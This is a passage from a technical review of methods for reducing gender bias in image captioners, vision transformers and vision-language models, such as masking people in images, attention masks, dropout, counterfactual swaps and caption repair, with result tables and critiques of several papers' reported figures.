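SFID had almost no effect. The threshold restored some of the gendered words that blanket projection had removed from captions of clear images, but it did not reliably distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones. On LLaVA-1.5, BioPro removed gendered words from 13% of captions of ambiguous images and nearly 12% of captions of clear ones. On LLaVA-NeXT, it removed more from clear images than from ambiguous ones. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed.

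The count does not check whether the word is correct, so a caption that calls a woman "a man" counts as preserving gender. The results also do not separate men from women, so the threshold might hide one gender more often than the other without the results showing it. The effect of λ is also unclear. According to the formula, a larger λ protects clear images by lowering the threshold, so the method should edit fewer images. But in the reported tests, raising λ from 2 to 4 reduced gendered words in both groups, as if the method had edited more.

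An image generator has no neutral option like the word "person", because its pictures usually suggest a gender. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, projection alone lowered the average share of the more common gender across ten occupations only from 93.2% to 92.1%. Lin and colleagues therefore added a term that moves prompts associated with one gender towards the other. This lowered the share to 67.8%, compared with 72.5% for *FairImagen*. When a prompt specified a gender, the pictures showed the wrong one only 0.2% of the time, so the researchers did not use the threshold when generating images.

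## Experiments that mask image regions

To edit an embedding, researchers first have to find which of its numbers encode gender. Masking an image seems easier, because the person is visible and a detector or a hand-drawn outline marks which pixels to cover.

Researchers can mask images at inference or during training. Masking the person at inference makes the model answer without seeing them, so an ordinary captioner can rely only on stereotypes associated with the scene. Masking during training teaches the model what to do when evidence is missing, and the trained model then receives whole images. With this training, a captioner can learn to write "person" instead of guessing a gender from the scene.

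### Teaching a captioner when not to guess

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used masks in training. It started from Show and Tell, an early captioning model in which an image network passes a summary of the picture to a small language network. In the paper's selection of COCO photographs, men outnumber women about three to one. Annotators sometimes specified a gender even when the picture didn't show it.

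Their method, Equalizer, adds two losses to ordinary caption training. For the first, the researchers cover the person's outline with the average colour of the image. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss penalizes any preference between the two words:

Confusion loss = |P("woman" | masked image) − P("man" | masked image)|

The second loss applies to the unmasked image. For a picture of a woman, it is

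Confident loss = P("man" | image) / (P("woman" | image) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, this loss is about 0.4. Moving half of the probability of "man" to "person" lowers it to 0.2, so the model can reduce the loss without committing itself to a gender.

The table shows the percentage of captions with the right gender, the wrong gender or no gendered word:

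| Training | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 / 34.1 / 19.6 | 75.1 / 4.2 / 20.7 |
| Confusion loss only (masks) | 46.0 / 24.8 / 29.1 | 61.1 / 3.5 / 35.4 |
| Confident loss only (no masks) | 56.2 / 16.0 / 27.8 | 67.6 / 4.2 / 28.3 |
| Both | 57.4 / 13.0 / 29.6 | 59.0 / 4.6 / 36.4 |

Women clearly benefited, as the full method called them men in 13.0% of captions, down from 34.1%. Men got fewer correct captions because the model more often chose a neutral word, so the gap between the groups narrowed partly because captions for men became vaguer. The masks also contributed less than the confident loss, which doesn't use them. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 13.9% with masks alone, 10.1% with the confident loss alone and 8.1% with both.

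The researchers then masked people in the test pictures too. A captioner without a default gender would mention men and women equally often. Equalizer's captions still used male words 1.98 times as often as female ones, down from 3.45 times without the confusion loss, which trains the model on masked images.

They also used heat maps to find the point in each picture that most influenced the word "man". That point lay on the person in only 45.2% of pictures of men, though this was up from 34.3% with ordinary training.

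### Fewer wrong words, but more gendered descriptions

The error rate counts only the gendered words in a caption. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, blanked out those words and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. Their score averages the classifier's confidence over all captions, counting wrong guesses as zero. A classifier that is 50% confident and right half the time scores 25.

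The original captioner's captions scored 46.7 and Equalizer's scored 51.3. Human captions, limited to the words that the model uses, scored 39.5. Equalizer's score was 11.8 points above that of the human captions, the largest gap among the nine captioners tested, even though Equalizer had cut the rate of wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7%. The result held with two other text classifiers. For skin tone, the gap barely changed.

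The researchers suggest that once Equalizer has chosen a gender, it adds words associated with that gender even if the picture doesn't support them. Another explanation is that correcting the gender makes existing stereotypes more informative. A captioner that mistakes a woman for a man may also describe her with words typical of men, which misleads the classifier. Once the captioner recognizes her as a woman, its stereotyped words help the classifier identify her gender. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the stereotypes grew stronger, but it isn't evidence that they weakened either.

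### Covering people in photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, covered people in the photographs given to image-only classifiers. One classifier named the objects in COCO photographs, and another named the activity in photographs from the imSitu dataset. An attacker then tried to infer the person's gender from the classifier's predictions. The researchers tested attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so chance was 50%. They measured the quality of the classifiers' predictions with F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels.

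| What the method hides | COCO leakage | COCO F1 | imSitu leakage | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 53.8 | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| Face | 69.5% | 51.8 | 75.7% | 37.3 |
| Person's outline | 65.7% | 48.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Box around the person | 64.0% | 41.8 | 63.1% | 22.8 |
| Regions chosen by a learned mask | 68.5% | 52.8 | 71.3% | 36.9 |
| Gender cues in a late hidden layer | 64.9% | 52.5 | 62.7% | 37.9 |

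Hiding the face had little effect on leakage. Hiding everything in a box around the person reduced leakage much more, but it also covered objects and body positions that the classifier needed, and F1 on imSitu fell by more than 40%.

Some leakage is unavoidable in this test. Even the correct object labels let an attacker guess gender correctly 67.7% of the time on COCO, because men and women appear with different objects. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until their F1 matched the model's, and measured how much more the model leaked. The original model leaked 9.9 points more than these labels. Covering the area inside the person's outline reduced the excess to 6.0 points, and covering the box around the person reduced it to 5.3.

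The learned mask tries to spare useful objects. A network produces a mask M for each image X and multiplies the two pixel by pixel to give X̂ = M · X. Training minimizes

β · |X − X̂| + task loss(X̂) − λ · gender attacker's loss(X̂)

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second keeps the objects recognizable, and the third favors masks that make the attacker fail. β and λ set the relative weights of the terms. Depending on the picture, the resulting masks hide a face, clothing or the entire person, while often leaving objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible. They reduced accuracy on COCO only slightly, but they lowered leakage by only 2 points. The same adversarial training worked better in a late hidden layer, where it reduced the excess leakage to 4.6 points.

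The researchers also added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the embedding just before the final classification. Of the methods tested, including blacking out faces or people, only the adversarial ones consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage than this noise.

### Why the background matters

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the main reason covering people achieves so little. The researchers made several altered versions of COCO photographs and trained a new image-only classifier on each version to predict gender. The last row is for a simple classifier that receives only three numbers per photograph.

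| What the classifier receives | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| White silhouette on a black background | 0.748 |
| Scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.708 |
| Positions of 17 body points | 0.648 |
| Average red, green and blue values | 0.580 |

Colour probably helps because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. The rectangle may also help, because its size and position reflect how the photographer framed the person. On OpenImages, another large collection, the scene with the person covered still gave an AUROC of 0.630.

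The researchers also examined the adversarial method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* and attributed 76.8% of the information it removed to the scene, not the person. They conclude that removing every gender cue from such datasets is unrealistic, since recognizing objects may depend on some of the same cues. They do not claim that every cue leads to unequal treatment. They recommend using methods that account for group differences and reporting results for each group.

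This objection is much stronger against masking at inference than against masking in training. At inference, the model can still guess a hidden person's gender from the rest of the scene. In training, the captioner should learn to disregard cues that remain visible, such as a kitchen or a snowboard. If masked images contained no such cues, Equalizer's confusion loss could correct an overall preference for "man" but could not teach the model to ignore the setting.

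Hirota and colleagues masked pictures for two other captioners, SAT and the more recent OSCAR, and applied the same score to the captions:

| What the mask hides | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The object most strongly linked to gender | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

Hiding the person mattered more than hiding the object, but with both hidden, about 60% of the excess over 25 remained. The researchers attribute much of this remainder to the language model, but that conclusion is too strong. Without any gender cue from the picture, a language model could write "baseball" too often, but not more often for pictures of men than for pictures of women. The classifier can beat chance only if some information about gender reaches the captions from the visible scene or the shape of the mask, though the language model may then exaggerate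 it.

The score also rises when the classifier is overconfident. A classifier that is right only half the time but always 78% confident scores 39. The results are stronger evidence that covering people lowers the score than that any particular component causes the rest of it.

### Finding the patches to ignore

A mask over the whole person also hides evidence that a face classifier needs. To predict hair colour, for example, the classifier has to see the hair but should ignore lipstick. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, try to find the misleading patches automatically. Their method, DSA, works on image-only vision transformers:

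1. Train one transformer to predict gender well and hair colour badly, by minimizing its gender loss minus its hair-colour loss. This "bias-only" model should learn to rely on cues such as eye shadow.
2. Select the patches that receive the most attention in this model. Change their pixels to make the model misjudge gender, while trying to preserve the evidence about hair colour. Such deliberately misleading images are called adversarial examples.
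3. Train a second transformer on the original images x and the altered images x′.

The second transformer minimizes

L = λ₁ · L_task(x) + λ₂ · L_task(x′) + λ₃ · L_attention

where L_attention penalizes differences between the attention weights for the two versions of an image. The λ values weight the three terms. At inference, this transformer receives ordinary photographs and needs no gender labels.

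The researchers predicted whether people in CelebA had gray hair, and age in bFFHQ, a set of faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the older people are men. For comparison, they tried plain attention masking, which completely hides the patches that get the most attention in the bias-only model.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | True positive gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
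|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 90.3% | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| CelebA, attention masking | 90.4% | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| CelebA, DSA | 91.0% | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| bFFHQ, ordinary training | 75.9% | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| bFFHQ, attention masking | 78.8% | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| bFFHQ, DSA | 78.8% | 28.6 | 26.5 |

DSA did better than plain masking on both datasets, though large gaps remained. The researchers argue that attention weights alone are a poor indicator of which patches affect the answer. In a third test, Waterbirds, which concerned birds and their backgrounds rather than people, DSA raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.6% and slightly narrowed gaps that were already small.

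Most of the improvement on CelebA came from aligning the attention weights. Without the alignment term, the equalized odds gap was 29.3 points, wider than with ordinary training, so altering the patches did not reduce the gap on its own.

The CelebA results for DSA also contain an inconsistency. The equalized odds gap here is an average, so the table implies that the false positive gap grew from 23.4 to 27.8 points. The paper also reports the difference in balanced accuracy between men and women, which by its definitions should equal the difference between the two gaps in the table. It does for the seven other methods on CelebA, apart from rounding. For DSA, the paper reports 0.3 points, but its other figures imply 2.2, so at least one of the three values is probably wrong.

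### Learned masks on attention

Tian, Du and Shen (2024), in *FairViT*, use the word "mask" more loosely. They divide the training photographs into ten parts, each from only one group, such as men. Each part i has its own learned mask Mᵢ and weight wᵢ in every attention head. The image-only transformer combines them and multiplies the result, element by element, with the head's output A:

A′ = (w₁M₁ + … + w₁₀M₁₀) ⊙ A

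Each training photograph updates only the mask and weight for its own part, but the sum in brackets is the same for every photograph. The masks therefore act as a fixed set of scaling factors, all initially equal to 1, and cannot locate and hide a face in a particular picture. The loss also has no fairness term. It combines ordinary classification loss with a "distance loss" that pushes the correct label's score above those of other labels.

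The results on CelebA were nevertheless good:

| Task and protected attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | True positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, gender | 74.0% → 84.0% | 32.5 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 1.2 |
| Expression, gender | 88.4% → 94.3% | 14.9 → 12.1 | 4.9 → 1.5 |
| Attractive, hair colour | 76.5% → 82.5% | 19.0 → 7.0 | 3.6 → 2.1 |

The masks and weights had to change during training. When they were fixed, the true positive gap for expression was 6.9 points, wider than with ordinary training. FSCL+, a competing method without masks, had a smaller true positive gap than FairViT on all three tasks, but its accuracy was 4.5 to 6.8 points lower. It also took almost seven times as long to run.

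### How later comparisons rank these methods

Tian and colleagues did not test DSA because its code was not public. On the smiling task, FairViT had a smaller equalized odds gap than the noise method in *FairNVT* but a larger parity gap.

Huang, Li and colleagues presented an image-only successor, Fair-GDMS, in *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (AAAI 2026). Like DSA, it first trains a model to predict the protected attribute and fail at the main task. It then masks the regions that consistently attract this model's attention and mixes the masked features into a second transformer. A small network also sorts photographs into four groups, such as men with long hair and women with short hair, and each group has some of its own attention parameters.

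When classifying hair colour on CelebA, Fair-GDMS had an equalized odds gap of 11.7 points and an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 25.9 points and 90.9% for DSA. When classifying attractiveness, it had a parity gap of 19.8 points, compared with 28.4 for FairViT, though FairViT was slightly more accurate (84.0% against 83.2%).

This ranking is weak evidence. The competitors' figures closely match those in their original papers, so the researchers probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. DSA's main results come from a smaller transformer. Its "demographic parity" figure is a gap in true positive rates, but Fair-GDMS compares it with a gap in positive predictions. Even the ordinary transformer in the ablation has the same scores as the smaller one that Qiang and colleagues used.

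A comparison within the new method is more informative. Group-specific attention alone gave an equalized odds gap of 18.8 points, and adding the masking stage lowered it to 11.7. Training rewards the second transformer for predicting gender as well as hair colour, so the masking stage did not lower the gap by erasing gender. An attacker should still be able to recover gender from the second transformer's features.

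### Blending in a face of the opposite gender

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, tested masking on GLIP, a VLM that locates objects named in a text prompt. They measured how often it reported objects that were not there:

Bias = Σ |false positive rate for men − false positive rate for women|

Summed over 66 kinds of objects in COCO, the gap came to 1.434, an average of about 2 percentage points per object. The same sum was 0.278 between random halves of the pictures of men and 0.359 between random halves of the pictures of women, so chance probably accounts for some of the 1.434.

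To find the source of the bias, the researchers removed gender from one input at a time. Masking people in the images lowered the score by 32.6%, while changing "man" and "woman" to "person" in the text lowered it by 15.5%. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, which has 20 kinds of objects, the reductions were 13.0% and 5.6%. Removing gender from both inputs lowered the score by less than the two separate reductions combined, so the effects overlap. The researchers note that their simple prompts, which were lists of object names, probably understate the influence of text.

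Their remedy works at inference and leaves the rest of the person visible. A face detector finds the face, a gender classifier labels it, and the system pastes in a stored face of the opposite gender. GLIP then uses the average of the image features with and without the new face. This reduced the bias by 22.0% on COCO and 9.0% on PASCAL-SENTENCE. Average precision on COCO, a measure of how well the model finds objects, fell slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2. A similar blend of gendered words in the text encoder reduced the bias by 7.8% on COCO and 1.2% on PASCAL-SENTENCE.

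The face blend achieved about two thirds of the reduction from covering whole people. It cannot help when the detector misses a face, and if a face's gender is misclassified, it is blended with a face of the same gender. Even blending faces of opposite genders rarely cancels gender exactly. For example, if the stored female face has a value of −2 on a gender direction, blending it with a man's face at +3 gives +0.5, and with one at +1 gives −0.5.

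The new face may also differ in age, skin tone or expression, so gender may not explain the whole effect. Pasting in a face of the same gender would be a useful control. The bias score also adds up absolute differences in false alarms, so anything that reduces GLIP's false alarms for everyone can lower the score without narrowing the relative gap between men and women.

### Which encoder to target

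The finding that images matter more may not hold for other VLMs. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one encoder at a time while freezing the rest of the model, without masking anything. One of their methods used celebrity photographs and captions that go against gender stereotypes about traits such as age, beards or smiling.

The researchers tested CLIP on VisoGender, which asks a model to identify the gender of people in occupational scenes. For pictures of two people, the paper reports an original gap of 0.30 between CLIP's accuracy for men and for women, although the separate accuracies it gives, 0.41 and 0.65, differ by 0.24. Retraining the text encoder lowered the gap to 0.17, and retraining the image encoder lowered it to 0.08. For pictures of one person, the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.05 with the retrained text encoder and to zero with the retrained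 image encoder.

The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder, but that the reverse is true of PaliGemma2, a generative VLM. If so, hiding people in the image should reduce bias more in CLIP than in PaliGemma2, whose text component would keep its associations. The evidence is indirect because a larger improvement shows which encoder responds better to this training data, and celebrity portraits may be more effective for training an image encoder than short captions are for training a text encoder.

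### Refilling the masked patches

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, used masks to fix a different problem with CLIP. Further training on a narrow set of images can make CLIP less reliable on unfamiliar ones. For example, if every red admiral butterfly in the new data sits on a flower, the model may start to rely on the flower to recognize the butterfly.

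They argue that random patch masks are poorly suited to breaking this link because they leave too many cues behind. Other models can plausibly reconstruct a picture after losing 75% of its patches. The researchers therefore use a heat map to find the patches that contribute most to the label. They mask either those patches, usually the object, or the remaining background, and fill the holes with patches from other images. The training loss is

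L = classification loss(x) + β · ‖f₀(x′) − f(x′)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ is the refilled one, f₀ is the original CLIP image encoder and f is the encoder in training.

Refilling the masked area makes the two encoders' outputs differ more than leaving it blank does. If a blank area replaces the flowers, both encoders can still recognize the butterfly, so there is little to correct. If part of a street scene replaces them, an encoder that has come to rely on flowers responds differently from the original CLIP, and the second term penalizes the difference. Masking the object generally worked best. The method had higher average accuracy than earlier ways of fine-tuning CLIP on five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet.

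Those tests cover object recognition under changes such as sketches and new backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues did not test protected attributes, so their results do not show whether the method reduces social bias. It could preserve that bias, because the original CLIP serves as the teacher. If the original encoder associates a nurse's uniform with women, the second term encourages the new encoder to do the same. To reduce the bias, the method would need a teacher without that association, or a loss like Equalizer's that penalizes favoring one gender when the image doesn't show the person's gender.

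## Experiments that mask words or block attention between words and image

Covering a person in a photograph doesn't change the caption, and captions also contain stereotypes. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) found that "suit" occurs with men 82% of the time in COCO's training captions, while "posing" occurs with women more than 60% of the time. Annotators tend to describe a man as standing and a woman as posing. A captioner trained on these captions learns the annotators' word choices along with the content of the pictures.

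The language component can be biased even without an image. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, gave three vision-language models sentences such as "The man is __" without an image and swapped the gender word. The swap changed the log probability of an activity by an average of 0.53 in ALBEF, 0.59 in TCL and 0.39 in ViLT, but only 0.15 in the text-only model BERT. If these are natural logarithms, the probability changed by a factor of about 1.7 in ALBEF and 1.2 in BERT.

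The researchers conclude that learning from images and text together strengthens stereotypes in the language component. Captions alone might have the same effect, because they describe people's activities far more often than the books and encyclopedia articles that BERT learned from. Training BERT on the same captions without the images would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Dropout

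Dropout randomly sets some of a model's attention weights and activations to zero at each training step. Developers normally use it to prevent overfitting, but Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* that it might also weaken stereotypes, because it interrupts the attention that reinforces associations between words.

They tested the idea on text-only models. They trained BERT for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia, raising dropout from 10% to 15% for attention weights and to 20% for activations. For comparison, they trained another BERT model from scratch on text that included sentences with swapped gender words.

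| Measure | Original | More dropout | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to jobs held mostly by women (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rating "a woman" as similar to such jobs (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gender-linked words after a person's name | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Gender gap in recognizing jobs from biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Quality of pronoun resolution (F1) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

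More dropout weakened the associations in artificial test sentences but had no effect on those in real biographies, which the researchers warn contain labelling errors. They also restored dropout to ALBERT, a smaller model that normally has none. The first correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.21 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the number of gender-linked words after names rose from 3.1 to 3.9.

The BERT results are the best from a search over nine dropout settings, and the original model had no additional training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training or from choosing the most favourable setting.

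### Swapping gender in images and words

FairVLP, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a VLM on pairs of examples that differ in gender:

1. Replace the gendered words in a caption, for example "man" with "woman".
2. Alter the image's pixels slightly until the model itself recognizes the opposite gender.
3. Hide random words in both captions and penalize the model if its predictions for the hidden words differ.

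The loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_words + α · KL(P_original ‖ P_swapped)

L_words is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are and is zero when they match. α sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers trained models with ALBEF's architecture on COCO and tested them on image–text pairs covering 52 activities and 13 occupations. They hid the activity or occupation and measured how much its probability changed when they swapped gender, relative to the change in the gender signal itself. These are the results for activities, in percentage points:

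| Training | Both swapped | Only image swapped | Only words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| More dropout | 11.2 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Swapped gender words, no KL term | 11.2 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| FairVLP, images only | 8.4 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| FairVLP, words only | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| FairVLP, both | 7.0 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

Dropout helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its randomness, which leaves the statistical relationships in the training data unchanged.

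The image-only variant lowered language-side bias by 20%, and the words-only variant lowered image-side bias by a third, so a method that changes only words can reduce bias that enters through the image. The researchers suggest that a mismatch between the gender in the picture and the gender in the caption works like extra training data and teaches the model to treat activities as independent of gender. The effect may also occur because both inputs pass through the same later layers, so weakening a link there affects both. The transfer was uneven for occupations, where the words-only variant lowered image-side bias from 14.2 to 9.6 but the image-only variant lowered language-side bias only from 3.2 to 2.9.

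The test favours FairVLP because it uses the same kind of altered image as the training and measures almost exactly what the training loss minimizes. Some of the test photographs also come from COCO, the training collection. The pixel changes are small, so a human viewer would still see the same person. The results therefore do not establish that the model treats real photographs of men and women alike. The random masks presumably cover gender words too. If so, the loss also penalizes the model for using visible evidence of gender. Image search accuracy fell only slightly, with the correct photograph ranked first in 78.9% of Flickr30K searches, down from 79.4%.

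### Repairing biased captions

LIBRA, which Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia introduced in 2023, corrects captions written by another model. It targets two errors, inferring gender from the setting and adding stereotyped details after recognizing the gender. Equalizer, an earlier method that masked people during training, reduced the first error, but the words in its captions other than explicit gender terms revealed more about gender.

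To create training examples, the researchers deliberately made human captions more biased:

- They hid the gender word and trained a classifier to guess it from the rest of the caption. If the guess was wrong, as it might be for a woman wearing a tie, they swapped the gender word to fit the stereotype.
- They masked 15% of the other words and had the language model T5 fill the gaps. They kept the new caption only if it made the gender easier to guess by a set margin.
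- They also combined the two changes.

A repair model then received the image and the biased caption, with 20% of the caption's words masked, and learned to reproduce the original caption. The masks discourage the model from copying the biased caption without using the image. At inference, the system masks 20% of the words in a captioner's output, and the repair model rewrites it.

The researchers tested LIBRA on nine captioners. Excess leakage measures how much more a model's captions reveal about gender than human captions do, through words other than gender terms.

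| Captioner | Excess leakage | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 → −0.3 | 23.6% → 5.7% |
| UpDn | 4.7 → 1.5 | 5.6% → 4.5% |
| ClipCap | 1.1 → −1.5 | 5.6% → 4.5% |
| GRIT | 3.1 → 0.7 | 3.5% → 4.1% |
| OSCAR | 2.4 → 0.3 | 3.0% → 4.6% |

Leakage fell for all nine captioners. The rate of wrong gender words fell for seven but rose for OSCAR and GRIT, which had started with the lowest rates. After repair, all nine rates lay between 3.9% and 5.7%, so the repair model probably replaces each captioner's gender prediction with its own.

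Hirota and colleagues found that many of the new errors occur when the picture gives too little evidence of a person's gender. In one example, OSCAR correctly calls a barely visible skateboarder a man, perhaps because more than 90% of the skateboarders in the data are men. Such stereotyped guesses are usually right on typical photographs, so a model that makes them can still have a low overall error rate. Reporting separate error rates for pictures that fit the stereotype and pictures that contradict it would help show whether a model relies on such guesses.

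The choice of corrupted captions mattered more for some captioners than for others. The researchers trained another repair model on randomly altered captions, without selecting the biased ones. For UpDn, this lowered leakage from 4.7 to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for LIBRA. For OSCAR, it lowered leakage only from 2.4 to 2.0. The rate of wrong gender words rose for both captioners.

Quality scores that compare a model's captions with human captions are hard to interpret because the human captions are biased. When LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" for a man beside a truck, one such score fell from 79.6 to 47.5, although the researchers consider both words valid. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, hardly fell for any captioner, but it relies on CLIP, which also has gender bias.

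In a later comparison, *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) also reports lower leakage with LIBRA, but a worse score on a measure based on how often captions use words for each gender.

### Further training on neutral captions

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, removed gender from the captions, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They trained versions of LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP for one more pass through the data, during which the share of neutral captions rose from 15% to 100%. They then trained the models on tasks such as answering questions and searching for images.

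On the question-answering test VQAv2, the gap in accuracy between questions about men, women and people of unspecified gender generally narrowed. For one version of LXMERT, it narrowed by 4.5 points, but the gap on another test, GQA, widened by 0.4 points. Overall accuracy on VQAv2 barely changed for ALBEF and BLIP. Performance fell on some other tasks; for example, a second version of LXMERT ranked the correct photograph first in 50.2% of searches, down from 54.4%.

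As a control, the researchers also gave the models an extra training pass with ordinary captions. This accounted for most of the gain in LXMERT's accuracy, and extra training may also explain some of the narrower gaps. Most results come from a single run, and fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds can produce noticeably different results.

Neutral captions had no consistent effect on the stereotypes in the models' final answers. On GQA, bias amplification, which compares a model's associations with those in its training data, fell for ALBEF but rose for BLIP. When Cabello and colleagues searched an image collection with neutral captions, all the models still returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women. The collection contains 1.7 times as many pictures of men, so most of that imbalance may come from the data. The researchers conclude that bias in a pretrained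 model, bias after training on a task, and gaps in accuracy between groups can change independently.

### Neutral queries for CLIP

A CLIP-type model doesn't write captions, but its text embeddings can still make a neutral query favour one gender. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, leave CLIP's weights unchanged and add a small network r after the text encoder:

h = z + r(z)

Here z is the original text embedding and h is the corrected one. For a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", the method creates a neutral version with "person" and two gendered versions with "woman" and "man". It then trains r to make the neutral version equally similar to both gendered versions. With two genders, the loss for one caption is half the difference between the two similarities:

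½ · |cos(h, u_woman) − cos(h, u_man)|

where u_woman and u_man are the original embeddings of the gendered captions. Two further losses keep the embeddings close to CLIP's originals and preserve the match with images. Training used about 170,000 image–caption pairs from COCO and required no labels for the people in the pictures.

The researchers tested searches of FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Attribute | MaxSkew@1000, adjectives | MaxSkew@1000, occupations | MaxSkew@1000, activities |
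|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.229 → 0.089 | 0.337 → 0.145 | 0.195 → 0.077 |
| Race | 0.622 → 0.493 | 0.574 → 0.457 | 0.683 → 0.466 |
| Age | 1.111 → 0.960 | 1.211 → 1.126 | 1.130 → 1.019 |

For a single occupation, the gender values would mean that the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 faces fell from 70% to 58%. Age bias fell much less. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, fell only slightly, from 65.4% to 65.2%.

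SANER also preserves gender when a prompt specifies it. With SANER, every picture Stable Diffusion generated from such prompts showed the requested gender. Projecting out the gender direction instead lowered the share of matching pictures to 58% for women and 79% for men. For prompts that named only an occupation, SANER moderately reduced the measured gender imbalance, from 0.51 to 0.39. For a single occupation, this would mean that the more common gender's share fell from 86% to 78%.

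Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that bias remains and suggest correcting the image encoder as well. The text loss alone cannot guarantee balanced searches, because a text embedding that is equally similar to the embeddings of "man" and "woman" may still be closer to photographs of men. An attacker can also still recover gender from the image embeddings, as is the case when a gender direction is projected out of the text embeddings.

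### Blocking attention in a generative VLM

With the attention masks in ViD, Zhao and colleagues aim to let the text use evidence from the image while keeping the language model's stereotypes from influencing the visual representation. They compared the five masks at inference, using LLaVA and 5,000 samples from FACET, balanced by gender:

| Links that the mask allows | Score | Answers that named a gender |
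|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary model) | 0.9274 | 100% |
| Image tokens to image tokens | 0.9995 | 9.3% |
| Text tokens to text tokens | 0.9988 | 4.9% |
| Text tokens to image tokens | 0.9908 | 95.8% |
| Image tokens to text tokens | 0.9994 | 0.2% |
| Text to image and image to text | 0.9938 | 90.4% |

They chose the mask that lets text tokens attend to image tokens, because it kept most answers usable. They also tuned the strength of the intervention separately for early, middle and late layers, and the late layers had the most influence.

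The theoretical argument for this mask has two weaknesses. The paper's proof assumes that the stereotype reaches the answer through links that a mask can cut, but a language model also stores associations in its weights, which the mask doesn't change. In LLaVA, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and the image usually comes before the question, so image tokens have little access to the question even without a mask.

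The main results use the same score:

| Model | FACET | COCO | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.927 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.998 | 0.966 → 0.980 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.890 → 0.981 | 0.925 → 0.999 | 0.975 → 0.984 |
| Shikra | 0.918 → 0.890 | 0.938 → 0.940 | 0.599 → 0.878 |

### Problems with ViD's score

The paper's formula scores an answer 0 if it names the correct gender and 1 if it names the wrong one. Answers that name no gender score 2, and the researchers say they exclude them. By this formula, LLaVA's score of 0.998 on COCO would mean that nearly every gendered answer was wrong, yet the researchers treat values near 1 as good in their main results. Those results most likely show the share of answers without an error.

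A separate test on FACET uses the opposite scale, where lower is better. ViD reduces this score from 0.114 to 0.097, the 14.7% improvement highlighted in the abstract. If the main score for LLaVA on FACET is one minus the error rate, errors fell from 7.3% to 0.7%, a reduction of 90%. The paper does not explain why the two sets of results disagree.

The exclusion rule also doesn't fit the numbers. When only image tokens could draw on text tokens, LLaVA named a gender in nine answers. If only those nine counted, a single error would lower the score to 0.889, so 0.9994 would be impossible. A score of 0.9994 would fit three errors among all 5,000 samples, if answers that named no gender counted as correct. In that case, three of the nine gendered answers were wrong.

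This problem matters less for the mask that the researchers chose, because coverage, the share of answers that name a gender, stayed fairly high in two of the three models. The paper's appendix gives these figures:

| Model | FACET | COCO | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% → 95.4% | 100% → 91.2% | 100% → 95.4% |
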